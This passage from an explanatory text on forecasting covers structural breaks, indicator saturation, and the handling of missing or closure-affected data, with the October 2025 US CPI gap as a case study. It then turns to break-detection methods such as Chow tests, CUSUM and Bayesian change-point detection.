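Analysts often do not know when the breaks occurred or how many there were. Saturation methods start with an indicator for nearly every date and keep the statistically significant ones. A regression cannot estimate as many indicators as it has observations, so analysts add them in blocks. In the simplest version, the analyst adds the indicators for the first half of the sample, notes which are significant, and then repeats this for the second half. The analyst then tests all the selected indicators together. Software such as Autometrics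 tries many different blocks.

With so many candidates, the significance level has to be strict. At 0.1%, about one in ten searches over 100 irrelevant indicators keeps one by mistake. In *Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation*, Castle, Doornik and colleagues (2015) simulated data without breaks and confirmed that the method kept false steps about as often as the chosen level implied.

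Finding the exact date is harder, because steps that end in neighbouring months differ in only one observation and the data hardly distinguish them. Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma (2026), in *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression*, show that for a break of a given size, even a very long series does not guarantee the exact date, so they look for a short window around it. Their method gives every candidate step a probability of being a real break. It also models outliers separately, because a search with only steps needs two, with opposite signs, to describe a single outlying month.

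### A good fit and a bad forecast for UK GDP

Saturation can describe a shock very closely and still ruin the forecasts, as Castle and colleagues found in an experiment with monthly UK GDP. They estimated an AR(1) for the logarithm of GDP on the 24 months of 2019 and 2020, then made one-step forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022. The estimation sample included April 2020, when GDP was 25.3% below its February level, according to figures from that year quoted by the CFM Survey.

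The plain AR(1) fitted the two years very badly but forecast well, with errors far smaller than those in the estimation sample. A saturation search at the 0.1% level then selected three impulse indicators, for April, October and December 2020, and four step indicators, ending in February, May, July and October 2020. With these indicators included, the typical error in the sample fell to 0.2%, close to that of an AR(1) fitted to the calm years from 2012 to 2018. But the forecasts were very poor, much worse than those of the plain AR(1).

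Part of their explanation is that shifts left out of a model push its lag coefficient towards one. In the running example, suppose half of a long sample comes from before the mean fell from 10 to 5, and half from after. Within each half, a value 1 above the mean is followed on average by a value 0.8 above it. But the difference between the two means doesn't shrink from one period to the next, which looks like a coefficient of one. Fitting an AR(1) to the whole sample mixes the two patterns and gives a coefficient of about 0.94, with an estimated mean of 7.5.

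This equation describes neither period correctly, but from a value of 5 it forecasts 5.15, which is closer to the correct forecast of 5 than the old equation's 6. It does better because its coefficient is near one, so its forecast nearly repeats the latest value. This advantage shrinks at longer horizons, where its forecasts drift back towards 7.5.

This mechanism is sound, but the UK estimates show little sign of it. The plain AR(1) had a lag coefficient of 0.80, well below one. Its forecasts stayed close to the latest value partly because that value was near the estimated mean. From a GDP index of 100, the published equation forecasts about 99. The model's in-sample errors also included those from the spring 2020 lockdown, and the forecast period had no shock as large.

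### Letting the lag coefficient change too

Castle and colleagues suspected that the model with indicators had failed because the lockdowns had changed the lag coefficient, which a step cannot represent. Their repair has two stages:

1. Search for step indicators at a strict significance level.
2. Multiply each selected step by lag 1, add these products to the model, and select again among the steps and the products.

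In the earlier example where r fell from 0.8 to 0.4 and the constant stayed at 2, the right equation is

y(t) = 2 + 0.4·y(t−1) + 0.4·step(t)·y(t−1) + e(t).

Before the break the two coefficients add up to 0.8, and afterwards only the 0.4 remains.

They tested the repair on 10,000 simulated series of 45 observations. In each, one parameter changed after observation 30 and returned to its old value after observation 40. The table shows the root mean squared error of one-step forecasts for observations 41 to 45. The disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. The column for the known process comes from a model that was given the form and dates of the breaks and estimated only the coefficients.

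| Temporary change | Known process | Plain AR(1) | Steps only | Steps and products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Lag coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.6 | 1.20 | 2.34 | 3.09 | 1.53 |
| Lag coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.75 | 1.21 |
| Constant falls from 5 to 0 | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

When the lag coefficient changed, using steps alone gave worse forecasts than ignoring the breaks. The steps captured the change in level but left a single lag coefficient for both periods, so the forecasts used the wrong coefficient. Adding the products removed most of the resulting error. When only the constant changed, adding the products made the forecasts worse, but by less than it improved them when the lag coefficient changed.

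Results on real data were mixed. In a model of UK unemployment estimated on data from 1862 to 2009, multiplying a 1974 step indicator by lagged unemployment cut the forecast error from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points. For wage growth over a similar period, the same kind of change cut the error from 3.36 to 2.59 points, but the error was lower still for the same model without indicators (1.89) and for a plain AR(1) (1.68).

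The repair did not work for UK GDP, the case that had prompted it. Castle and colleagues instead dropped all the step indicators and kept impulse indicators only for March and April 2020, or for March to May, based on a separate analysis of quarterly data. With two impulse indicators, the lag coefficient was 0.79, almost the same as in the plain AR(1), but its standard error was 0.04 rather than 0.13. They concluded that changed dynamics had not been the problem and that such modelling often needs judgement.

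The dates of the original indicators suggest a simpler reason for the bad forecasts. A forecast for 2021 sets every indicator to zero, but in the training data that was true only in November 2020, because the last step ended in October and December had its own impulse. The constant in every forecast therefore depended on that single month, when England was in its second lockdown. Multiplying the steps by the lag could not help, because it added no information about the months after October.

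## Closures and missing periods

A zero or missing figure for one month can damage a forecast. A theatre that closes for January sells no tickets, while one whose booking system fails may sell as many as usual but have no record of them. Both may enter a 0 for January, and a model that uses January's figure as a lag will treat the two zeros alike.

### What a zero can mean

The right treatment depends on why the figure is zero or missing.

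| Event | What happened | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A closure stops the activity | Sales or arrivals really were zero | Keep the zero in the record, mark the month as closed, and do not use it as a guide to the level after reopening |
| A closure or a capacity limit hides demand | People wanted at least as much as they could buy | Treat the figure as a lower limit on demand |
| Measurement stops | The activity continued but nobody recorded it | Mark the value as missing and, if the model needs one, estimate it |

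A single event can belong in more than one row. When a country closes its border, tourist arrivals are zero even though some people still want to visit. An analyst should keep the zero when forecasting arrivals but drop it when forecasting the demand for travel.

Capacity limits are easy to misread because the figures look normal. Suppose a museum that usually has 10,000 visitors a month reopens with a limit of 6,000. The record shows 6,000 every month, as it might after a location shift, but visits may return to 10,000 as soon as the limit ends. Statisticians call such figures censored. A model of demand can treat 6,000 as the minimum demand in those months rather than the actual demand.

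### How one gap spreads through the lags

After a closure cuts the running example to zero, the AR(1) forecast for the next month is 2. If the series reopens at 10, that forecast is 8 too low. If the closure continues, the forecast stays at 2 each month and is always too high, because a closed venue stays at zero rather than recovering gradually.

A seasonal lag repeats the false signal a year later. Consider the model

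forecast = 2 + 0.5·(lag 1) + 0.3·(lag 12).

When the series is steady at 10, the model forecasts 10. In the month after the closure it forecasts 5, because lag 1 is zero. A year after the closure it forecasts 7, because lag 12 is zero, even if business has been normal for the eleven months since. A seasonal naive model would forecast zero for that same month.

Missing values cause a different problem if the analyst simply deletes their rows. In the six-month table at the start, suppose April's figure is missing. If the analyst deletes April and then takes the previous row as lag 1, May's lag 1 becomes the March figure, which is two months old. Nothing in the table reveals the mistake. In the running example, values two months apart follow

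y(t) = 3.6 + 0.64·y(t−2) + disturbances,

so from a last value of 6 the right forecast is 7.44, but the AR(1) forecasts 6.8. Longer lags go wrong for longer. For the next twelve months, the value twelve rows back is thirteen months old, so a shop's December forecast uses the previous November instead of the previous December.

Calendar-indexed lags prevent gaps in the data from shifting a lag to the wrong month. The analyst lists every month, including the empty ones, and looks up each lag by its date. If that month has no data, the lag appears as missing.

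Dropping incomplete rows shrinks the training data. With twelve lags, one missing value makes thirteen rows incomplete, once as the target and twelve times as an input. If a share q of the values is missing at random, the share of complete rows with p lags is (1 − q)^(p+1). The table loses 23% of its rows with 2% missing and twelve lags, and 82% with 1% missing and all 168 hourly lags of a week.

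Models of growth or inflation lose more rows than models of levels, because one missing price level removes two monthly changes. If the model uses twelve lagged changes as inputs, this leaves fourteen rows incomplete. The missing level also removes two twelve-month changes, one in the missing month and one a year later.

### The missing US price index for October 2025

The US consumer price index (CPI) and unemployment rate both have a gap in October 2025, when a lapse in funding shut much of the federal government from October 1 to November 12. Until then, the CPI had appeared every month since January 1921 and the unemployment rate every month since January 1948, as O'Trakoun notes in *Phantom Figures* (2025).

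The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces both figures, could not send staff to collect October prices. It decided against collecting them later because respondents might not remember them accurately and it lacked the staff to collect two months of data in two weeks. For a few items, such as gasoline and cars, BLS uses data from other sources, and it could still get most of that data.

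The CPI calculation needs a price for every month, even a month for which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes no index. The BLS paper *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* describes how the agency filled the gap in October. BLS normally estimates a missing price from the price changes of similar items in the same month. It had no such changes for October, so it carried forward the last price collected, which for most goods and services was the September price. When BLS collected prices again in November, it compared them with the September prices, so the November change covered two months and brought the level up to date.

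Rents took much longer to correct. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel every six months. Each month, the rent index changes by the sixth root of the six-month change in that month's panel. If rents rise 1.5% in six months, for example, the index rises about 0.25% that month. The panel due in October had last reported in April, so BLS reused its April rents. This made the six-month change zero, and the index did not move.

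The November panel covered different homes, whose rents had changed by a normal amount since May, so it did not offset the flat October. The correction did not come until April 2026, when BLS surveyed the skipped panel again and took the sixth root of its twelve-month change.

In its November *Consumer Price Index* release (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not report a monthly change in the overall index for either October or November. It reported a seasonally adjusted two-month rise of 0.2% and a twelve-month rate of 2.7%, down from 3.0% in September. Fortune (2025) reported that several economists blamed the shutdown for the surprisingly low figures, and that housing looked the most distorted. Housing makes up more than 40% of core CPI, which excludes food and energy.

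### How much the rent method mattered

BLS later recalculated the rent index using other methods to fill in the missing October data. The table shows four of these alongside the published method. The last column is calculated from the index levels.

| Method for October 2025 | Rise in rent index, October | Twelve-month rent inflation, March 2026 | Rise in rent index, April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
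| Carry April's rents forward (published) | 0% | 2.56% | 0.49% |
| Copy November's change | 0.24% | 2.81% | 0.26% |
| Average September's and November's changes | 0.26% | 2.83% | 0.23% |
| Use the panel's average change since 2021 | 0.44% | 3.01% | 0.05% |
| Simulate each home from its history, adjusting for ageing | 0.53% | 3.11% | −0.04% |

By April 2026 every method gave nearly the same index level, between 445.0 and 445.1, because the skipped panel had reported again. Until then, the published twelve-month rate was 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points below the alternatives for rents and 0.28 to 0.61 points below for owners' equivalent rent, which estimates what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Given the weights of both in the CPI, overall inflation in November 2025 would have been about 2.8% to 2.9% under the alternative methods instead of 2.7%.

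Nobody knows what the October panel would have reported, so the comparison shows how far the methods differ but not which was right. The April survey provides some evidence, because it added 0.49% to the index for a change that would normally have been spread over two surveys. If the panel's rents had risen evenly over the year, October's share would have been about 0.24%, close to the estimates from the two methods that used neighbouring months. The methods based on history gave higher figures because rents had risen faster in earlier years. They filled the gap using an outdated mean, much as an AR(1) model keeps forecasting a return to the old mean after a location shift.

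BLS had good reasons to carry prices forward. Choosing a new method at the last minute could have looked like manipulation and would have required public consultation and changes to tested software. A forecaster who only needs a sensible lagged value does not face these constraints and need not treat October's flat reading as a real pause in rents.

### Several versions of the same month

Users of the CPI filled the gap in different ways. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland runs a nowcasting model, which estimates inflation for the current month before the official figure appears, and needs past monthly changes as inputs. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) sets out its repair:

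1. Take the model's own estimate of October inflation, as it stood on December 17, the day before the November release.
2. Use it to calculate an October price level from September's.
3. Compare that level with the official November level to get an implied November change.

The October and November changes together match the official data, but any error in the October estimate also appears in November with the opposite sign. If the model had estimated 0.3% for October, for example, the two-month rise of 0.2% would have implied a fall of about 0.1% in November. The next forecasts would then have used two distorted lags.

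The same bank made a different choice for its median CPI, which tracks the middle of the price changes across items. In the Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025), each item gets the same monthly growth rate in October and November,

g = (November index / September index)^(1/2) − 1.

The bank chose an even split because it does little harm to the median, which is meant to show the trend. The bank even ignored the October prices that BLS had published. BLS used an equivalent method, the geometric mean of September and November, for seasonal adjustment, which normally needs 60 consecutive months of data. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces a separate measure of consumer inflation, also planned to average the two months, according to radio station WKZO.

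A fourth approach extrapolates the missing value from past inflation. Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025), a post on a website about inflation-linked bonds, quotes a synthetic October index of 325.604, which is September's index raised by 0.25%, the average monthly rate over the previous year. The table applies three of these approaches to the overall index before seasonal adjustment, which was 324.800 in September and 324.122 in November.

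| Method | October 2025 index | Change in October | Change in November | Twelve-month change to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carry September forward | 324.80 | 0% | −0.21% | 3.9% |
| Geometric mean of September and November | 324.46 | −0.10% | −0.10% | 4.0% |
| Continue at the past year's average rate | 325.60 | +0.25% | −0.46% | 3.7% |

A model that multiplies the previous month's change by 0.5 would produce December forecasts that differ by up to 0.18 points, depending only on how the user filled in the missing October value.

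### The same gap a year later

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) did not fill the gap for October 2025, which was the base month for annual inflation in October 2026. Its October 2026 release, *Consumer Price Index* (2026), gives an index level of 337.511 and a seasonally adjusted monthly rise of 0.4%, but has a dash in place of the annual rate. It gives annual rates for only a few items whose October 2025 figures BLS had recovered, including gasoline (up 37.4%), new vehicles (up 0.7%) and used vehicles (down 3.3%). Cameron's news report, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026), gives the monthly rise and explains why there was no annual rate.

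Leaving the cell empty was the cautious choice because the three ways of filling it give rates ranging from 3.7% to 4.0%. A forecaster whose model uses twelve-month inflation must still handle a second missing value a year after the shutdown.

The copied rents also affect annual inflation a year later. The rent index was too low from November 2025 to March 2026, and those months are the base for the annual rates from November 2026 to March 2027. Since the current index is correct in the later period, annual rent inflation should be too high by about as much as it was too low before. A model that uses monthly changes has a similar problem in April 2027, when its lag 12 will be the catch-up month, April 2026. The housing index rose 0.6% that month, compared with 0.3% in May and 0.1% in June, and a seasonal model could treat this as a regular April increase.

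### The lost unemployment rate

BLS could not recover the October unemployment rate, because it comes from interviews with households about a particular week. Employers keep payroll records, so BLS could collect October job numbers later. Households keep no equivalent record of whether each member was looking for work. In *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*, Wiseman quotes former BLS head Erika McEntarfer explaining that the survey cannot be done in retrospect.

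The gap also affected November's estimate because the official estimator uses a lag. Three-quarters of the households surveyed in one month are normally surveyed again the next, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the change in their answers to make its estimates more precise. According to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, BLS replaced the usual one-month change with the change from September to November, which avoided treating a two-month lag as a one-month lag.

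The repair was correct but less precise, because only half the households appeared in both months. This raised the standard error of the unemployment rate by 6%. Fewer responses than usual added 4%, and measuring the change over two months instead of one added 12%. Together these raised the change needed for statistical significance from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points.

O'Trakoun considered using the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits as a substitute for October's missing unemployment rate. That share had long moved with the official rate, but it stayed at 1.3% when the official rate began to rise. New workers often do not qualify for benefits, and the long-term unemployed may have used theirs up, so the substitute could miss the groups that were struggling.

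### A test with known answers

BLS also lost the October and November 2025 data from its household spending surveys, which supply the weights given to each item in the CPI. *Addressing missing consumer expenditure data due to the 2025 lapse in appropriations* (Stockburger and Perrins, 2026) describes tests in which BLS removed October and November from earlier years, tried five methods of filling the gap and compared the results with the removed data. Unlike the rent comparison, these tests can measure accuracy.

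| Method | Average error in monthly spending | Error in annual CPI inflation, December 2023 to December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give more weight to responses from nearby months | 0.083% | 0.047 points |
| Use last year's figure, raised for inflation | 0.080% | 0.065 points |
| Linear interpolation | 0.096% | 0.015 points |
| ARIMA forecast | 0.091% | 0.004 points |
| Echo state network | 0.110% | 0.013 points |

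The largest error in monthly spending came from an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. Using last year's figure worked best for spending and worst for inflation, so the choice of method depended on the use. All the differences were small, and every method gave an inflation rate of 2.8% after rounding to one decimal place.

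The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chose to reweight responses because this was the simplest method and the least likely to delay publication. Its diary survey of everyday purchases counts September and December twice each to make up for the missing data. This may work well for totals, but it can miss seasonal purchases such as Thanksgiving turkeys, which few people buy in September. The bureau's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* records that one of its expert panels used turkeys as an example of highly seasonal goods that need a more sophisticated method.

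The tests removed ordinary months from fairly ordinary years, so they show how well the methods fill in missing measurements. They are much weaker evidence of how well the methods estimate months when spending itself was unusual.

### Comparing the remedies

In the running example, the forecast error under each remedy depends on the length of the gap. Suppose measurement stops for one, three or six months while the series carries on as usual, and the forecaster must predict the first month after the gap. The table gives the expected squared error when c and r are known. With no gap, it would be 1.

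| Value used for the missing lag | One-month gap | Three-month gap | Six-month gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 66.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| The long-run mean, 10 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| The last observed value | 1.71 | 2.74 | 3.62 |
| The model's own forecast | 1.64 | 2.31 | 2.66 |

Carrying the last value forward adds little error over a one-month gap, but it gives larger errors than using the mean once the gap reaches four months, because the old value then contains little information about the present. Deleting the missing rows gives the same errors as carrying forward in this example, since lag 1 becomes the last observed value. For a series that normally grows, such as a price index, carrying forward also makes the filled values too low on average.

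Interpolation is missing from the table because it needs the value after the gap, which is the value to be forecast. It is more useful for repairing training data. For a single missing month in the running example, the best estimate from the two neighbours is

10 + 0.488·(previous value − 10) + 0.488·(next value − 10).

Linear interpolation gives each neighbouring value a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.488, so it is almost as good. But interpolated values can leak future data into a back-test. A test forecast dated the end of October 2025 would be invalid if it used an October figure calculated from November prices, which were not yet available.

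Filling a gap with a single value also hides the uncertainty in that value. The interpolated month in the example still has a standard error of 0.78, but the regression treats it as a measurement. One solution is to fill the gap many times with random draws from the range of plausible values, fit the model to each version and see how much the forecasts vary.

### Predicting without updating

A Kalman filter handles gaps without a separate filling step. It keeps a running estimate of the true value of a series, along with the variance of that estimate. Forecasters also use such filters to track changing coefficients, but here the coefficients are fixed. For an AR(1), the filter repeats these steps every month:

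1. Predict the new value as c + r·(old estimate). The variance of this prediction is P = r²·(old variance) + q, where q is the variance of the disturbances.
2. If there is an observation, calculate its weight K = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the measurement error. Move the estimate towards the observation by a fraction K of the difference, and reduce the variance to (1 − K)·P.
3. If there is no observation, skip step 2 and keep the prediction and its variance.

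The table shows the running example with q = 1, an exact observation of 6 in month 0, and no observations in the next three months.

| Month | Prediction | Variance | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (missing) | 6.80 | 1.00 | 4.8 to 8.8 |
| 2 (missing) | 7.44 | 1.64 | 4.9 to 10.0 |
| 3 (missing) | 7.95 | 2.05 | 5.1 to 10.8 |
| 4 | 8.36 | 2.31 | 5.4 to 11.3 |

The predictions are the AR(1)'s ordinary multi-step forecasts, so the last row of the previous table has the same squared error of 2.31 after a three-month gap. The filter also computes how the variance of its prediction grows during the gap, and uses that variance to weight the next observation. Suppose every observation has a measurement error with variance 1. A new observation then gets a weight of 0.58 in normal times, but 0.71 after a three-month gap because the filter's prediction has become less reliable.

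The filter also preserves training data. For a model with twelve lags, it keeps estimates of the last twelve values, so a single missing month removes one observation instead of thirteen rows. The analyst can then estimate the coefficients from the forecast errors in the observed months, giving less weight to errors with a larger variance. A second pass backwards through the data, called smoothing, improves the estimates inside the gap by using later observations.

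All of this assumes that the series followed its usual equation during the gap. If the mean fell from 10 to 5 in that time, the filter would still predict a return to 10, and its intervals would be too narrow.

### Telling a network what is missing

Neural networks need a number in every input cell, so a common approach is to fill the gap and add two inputs. One is a mask, which is 1 for an observed value and 0 for a filled one. The other counts the time since the last observation. For monthly values of 10.4, missing, missing and 9.1, the mask is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the count is 0, 1, 2, 0. The network can then learn to rely less on old values.

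Some networks build this into the filling step, using

filled value = mean + exp(−w·d)·(last value − mean),

where d is the time since the last observation and training sets w. For the running example the best w is 0.223, because exp(−0.223·d) equals 0.8^d. The filled values are then the same as the Kalman filter's predictions. A network may do better than the filter when the relation is nonlinear, but it has to learn from examples what the filter gets from its equation.

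A network trained on a complete series has no examples of missing values to learn from, because its mask was always 1. Analysts can create them by hiding values at random during training, in stretches as long as the gaps they expect. Random gaps differ from real ones if the reason for the gap matters. A missing sales report may mean that the shop has closed, while a missing sensor reading may mean only that a battery has failed. A single mask cannot distinguish these cases, so closed and unmeasured periods need separate markers.

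Closure zeros also distort the mean and standard deviation used for scaling. If a 12-month window contains nine values of 10 and three closure zeros, its mean is 7.5 and its standard deviation is 4.3, although the series never varied while the venue was open. Calculating both from only the open months avoids this.

### Border closures and the demand behind them

The New Zealand forecasting test described earlier spans a border closure. The country shut out almost all foreign visitors in March 2020 and did not fully reopen until mid-2022. Forecast errors for service industries rose sharply during the pandemic, but the border closure was not the only cause. Tourism is only part of services, and lockdowns also closed domestic businesses.

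Part of the increase also came from measuring growth over a year. Suppose a closure cuts output by 10% for one quarter and output then fully recovers. Annual growth is −10% in that quarter, zero in the next three, then +11% when the closed quarter becomes the base. A forecast that repeats the last value therefore makes four large errors. It misses by about 10 points in both the closed quarter and the next, and by about 11 points in the same two quarters a year later.

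How a forecaster should treat a closure depends on what the forecast is for, as an example with tourist arrivals shows. Arrivals, in thousands, normally follow the running AR(1) with a mean of 10. The border closes for months 1 to 3 and reopens with arrivals of 6, which then recover at the usual speed. One forecaster uses the recorded zeros as lags. A second replaces them with normal demand of 10. A third does the same but forecasts zero for any month covered by an announced border closure.

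| Month | Actual arrivals | Forecast from recorded zeros | Forecast from normal demand | Normal demand and announced closures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (closed) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 (closed) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 (closed) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 (open) | 6 | 2 | 10 | 6.8 would need a lag of 6; forecast 10 |
| 5 (open) | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Measured against arrivals, the forecaster who imputed normal demand does worst, with absolute errors totalling 34 thousand, compared with 18 thousand for the one who used the recorded zeros. But the forecasts based on imputed demand estimate how many people would come if the border were open, and it was closed in three of the five months, so arrivals in those months cannot test them. Using the recorded zeros gives a lower error only because a forecast of 2 thousand happens to be close to zero. The third forecaster, who adds the announced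 closures, has a total error of 4 thousand. All of it comes from month 4, when this forecaster also expects 10 thousand arrivals because no lag from the closed months could show that demand had fallen.

Imputing normal demand suits an airline that wants to know how many seats a reopened route might fill, or a hotel claiming compensation for lost business. It does not suit a hotel planning how to pay next month's wages. That hotel needs

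expected sales = (probability of being open)·(expected sales if open).

If a hotel has a 70% chance of reopening and would have sales of 10 if open, its expected sales are 7. Actual sales will be either about 10 or zero, so the hotel also needs to know whether it could survive a month without sales.

Imputation becomes riskier as a closure lengthens. Filling one month of a long series with normal demand barely affects the estimates. Filling two years adds 24 months of data based on the analyst's assumption that demand stayed normal, and a model trained on them will forecast a return to normal because the filled values show no drop. If the analyst also uses those months as targets in a back-test, the errors measure how well the model agrees with the imputation, so only data from after the reopening can show whether visitors have returned.

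## Detecting and dating a break

After a sudden change, a forecaster needs to know whether the series has moved to a new level and, if so, when. Dating past breaks helps in choosing training data, and it is easier than detecting a new break because the full history includes what happened after each one. A forecaster who receives one value at a time needs a warning when a break occurs, and must decide each month whether the evidence is strong enough to act on.

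### Testing a date known in advance

The Chow test suits a break whose date the analyst knows beforehand, such as the day a law took effect. The analyst fits one equation to the whole sample, then separate equations to the data before and after that date, and compares the sums of squared residuals (SSR):

F = [(SSR of one equation − SSR of two equations) / p] / [SSR of two equations / (n − 2p)],

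where p is the number of coefficients in each equation and n is the number of observations. Two equations always fit at least as well as one. If nothing has changed, F is about 1 on average.

Suppose the constant in the running example falls from 2 to 1 halfway through 120 months. The sum of squared residuals is typically about 130 with one equation for the whole period and 116 with a separate equation for each half. With p = 2, F is 7, well above the 5% critical value of 3.1. The two sums differ by only 12%, although the mean has halved, because the single equation fits much of the shift through a higher lag coefficient.

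The critical value of 3.1 is valid only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tests every date in the middle 70% of the sample and reports the largest F needs a threshold of about 5.9, because the largest of many values is often high by chance.

### Searching for several unknown dates

The Bai-Perron method estimates several breaks at once. For a given number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the total sum of squared residuals when each segment has its own coefficients. Step-indicator saturation selects individual steps by their statistical significance.

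This example uses six monthly values, 10, 11, 6, 5, 9 and 10, and fits only a mean to each segment. The table shows the best fit for each number of breaks.

| Breaks | Best segments | SSR | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10, 11, 6, 5, 9, 10 | 29.5 | 11.3 |
| 1 | 10, 11 / 6, 5, 9, 10 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 10, 11 / 6, 5 / 9, 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | as above, with one pair split | 1.0 | 1.8 |

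The SSR never rises when the analyst adds a break, so it cannot show how many breaks there are. The last column is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

BIC = n·log(SSR/n) + (number of parameters)·log(n),

which charges for each extra mean and date. It is lowest with two breaks. An analyst who added breaks one at a time and stopped when the BIC rose would have found none, because a single break cannot describe a fall followed by a recovery.

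Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since there are about 183 million ways to place five breaks in 120 months. Dynamic programming avoids this by reusing the solutions to shorter problems:

best(m, t) = the minimum over j of [best(m − 1, j) + SSR(j + 1 to t)].

Here best(m, t) is the lowest SSR for the first t months with m breaks, and j is the last month before the final segment. In the example, the best split of the first four months is 10, 11 / 6, 5, with an SSR of 1.0. The program stores this result and adds 0.5 for the segment 9, 10. For 120 months, it needs the SSR of only 7,260 segments, however many breaks it considers.

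### Raising an alarm as data arrive

A forecaster working in real time can accumulate evidence with a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k).

In this formula, z(t) is the latest one-step forecast error divided by its usual standard deviation, and it is positive when the forecast was too high. The allowance k makes S drift back to zero in normal times. The method signals an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum with the opposite sign detects forecasts that are too low.

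Suppose the constant in the running example falls from 2 to 0.5, so forecasts are on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. With k = 0.5, S rises by about 1 a month. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Month after the shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| z | 1.9 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| S | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

With a threshold of 4, the alarm comes in month 5. By then the forecaster has issued five bad one-step forecasts, with an expected squared error of 3.25 instead of 1. Four-month-ahead forecasts made during this time are too high by 4.4 on average.

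A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a break. The statistical software company SAS publishes average figures for both, for a CUSUM that detects shifts in one direction with k = 0.5.

| Threshold | Periods between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 1.5 | Delay for a shift of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 118 | 3.75 | 17.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 4.75 | 26.7 |
| 5 | 931 | 5.75 | 38.0 |
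| 6 | 2,553 | 6.75 | 51.3 |

Monitoring for shifts in both directions with a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every 168 periods on average. That is one every 14 years for a single monthly series, about seven a year across 100 such series, and one a week for an hourly series.

The best k depends on the size of the shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift the forecaster wants to catch, or 0.75 in this example. According to the SAS figures, k = 0.75 with a threshold of 3 leaves the delay at 4.7 periods and lengthens the time between false alarms from 335 periods to 443. But it takes 39 periods to catch a shift of 0.5, up from 27.

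These rates apply when the forecaster knows the usual standard deviation of the errors. If it is 1.2 but the forecaster uses 1, false alarms occur about once every 110 periods instead of once every 335.

### Why one odd value is not enough

The table shows how the CUSUM responds to the earlier example, a 6 after a long spell at 10, for three possible causes, assuming no other disturbances.

| Cause of the 6 | S in month 1 | S in month 2 | S in month 3 |
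| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typing error | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fading shock | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Immediate location shift | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

All three give the same S in month 1. Lowering the threshold to 3 would trigger the alarm immediately, but typing errors would also trigger it.

Bayesian online change-point detection expresses this doubt as probabilities. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of observations since the last break. When a new value arrives, the method takes four steps:

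1. For each run length, calculate how likely the new value is, given the earlier values in that run.
2. Multiply this by the run length's previous probability and by 1 − H, where H is the chance of a break each month. The result is the weight on the run continuing.
3. Multiply H by the likelihood of the new value if it starts a new run. The result is the weight on a break.
4. Divide all the weights by their total to turn them into probabilities.

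The forecast is then an average of the forecasts for each run length, weighted by these probabilities.

A simpler example is a series that has varied independently around 10 for years, with a standard deviation of 1. If H is 1% and a new level would come from a normal distribution centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5, a value of 6 raises the probability of a break to 81%.

This confidence comes from leaving outliers out of the model. Suppose 3% of values are outliers, scattered as widely as the first values after a break. Once the 6 is observed, the probability of a break is 24%, compared with 71% for an outlier and 5% for an ordinary low value. Outliers were three times as likely as breaks before the 6, and they remain so because both explanations make a 6 equally likely.

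If the next value is 6.2, the probability of a break in the first month rises to 97%. If it is 9.9, the probability falls to 1%. But the forecaster has to issue a forecast before that value arrives. The model with outliers forecasts 9.1, which is 3.1 too high if the level has moved to 6. The model without them forecasts 6.9, which is 3.1 too low if the 6 was a misprint. For quarterly GDP, waiting for the next value takes three months.

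A second value is less useful for distinguishing a location shift from a fading shock. In the AR(1), even the best cut-off for the month 2 value misclassifies about a third of cases.

### Breaks that do not exist

All these methods can mistake slow, ordinary movements for breaks. The risk is greatest in series with long memory, where the correlation between values k steps apart shrinks only in proportion to k^(2d−1), with d between 0 and 0.5. If d is 0.3, the correlation at 200 steps is still 40% of the correlation at 20 steps. Such a series can stay above or below its mean for so long that it seems to have changed level.

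Nikseresht (2026), in *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling*, proves that when a BIC that assumes independent errors is applied to a long-memory series with no breaks, the probability that it selects at least one break tends to one as the series lengthens. One false break reduces the SSR by an amount that grows like n^(2d), while the BIC's penalty grows only like log(n). With a memory parameter of d = 0.3, going from 1,000 days to 10,000 multiplies the reduction by about four but raises the penalty by only a third.

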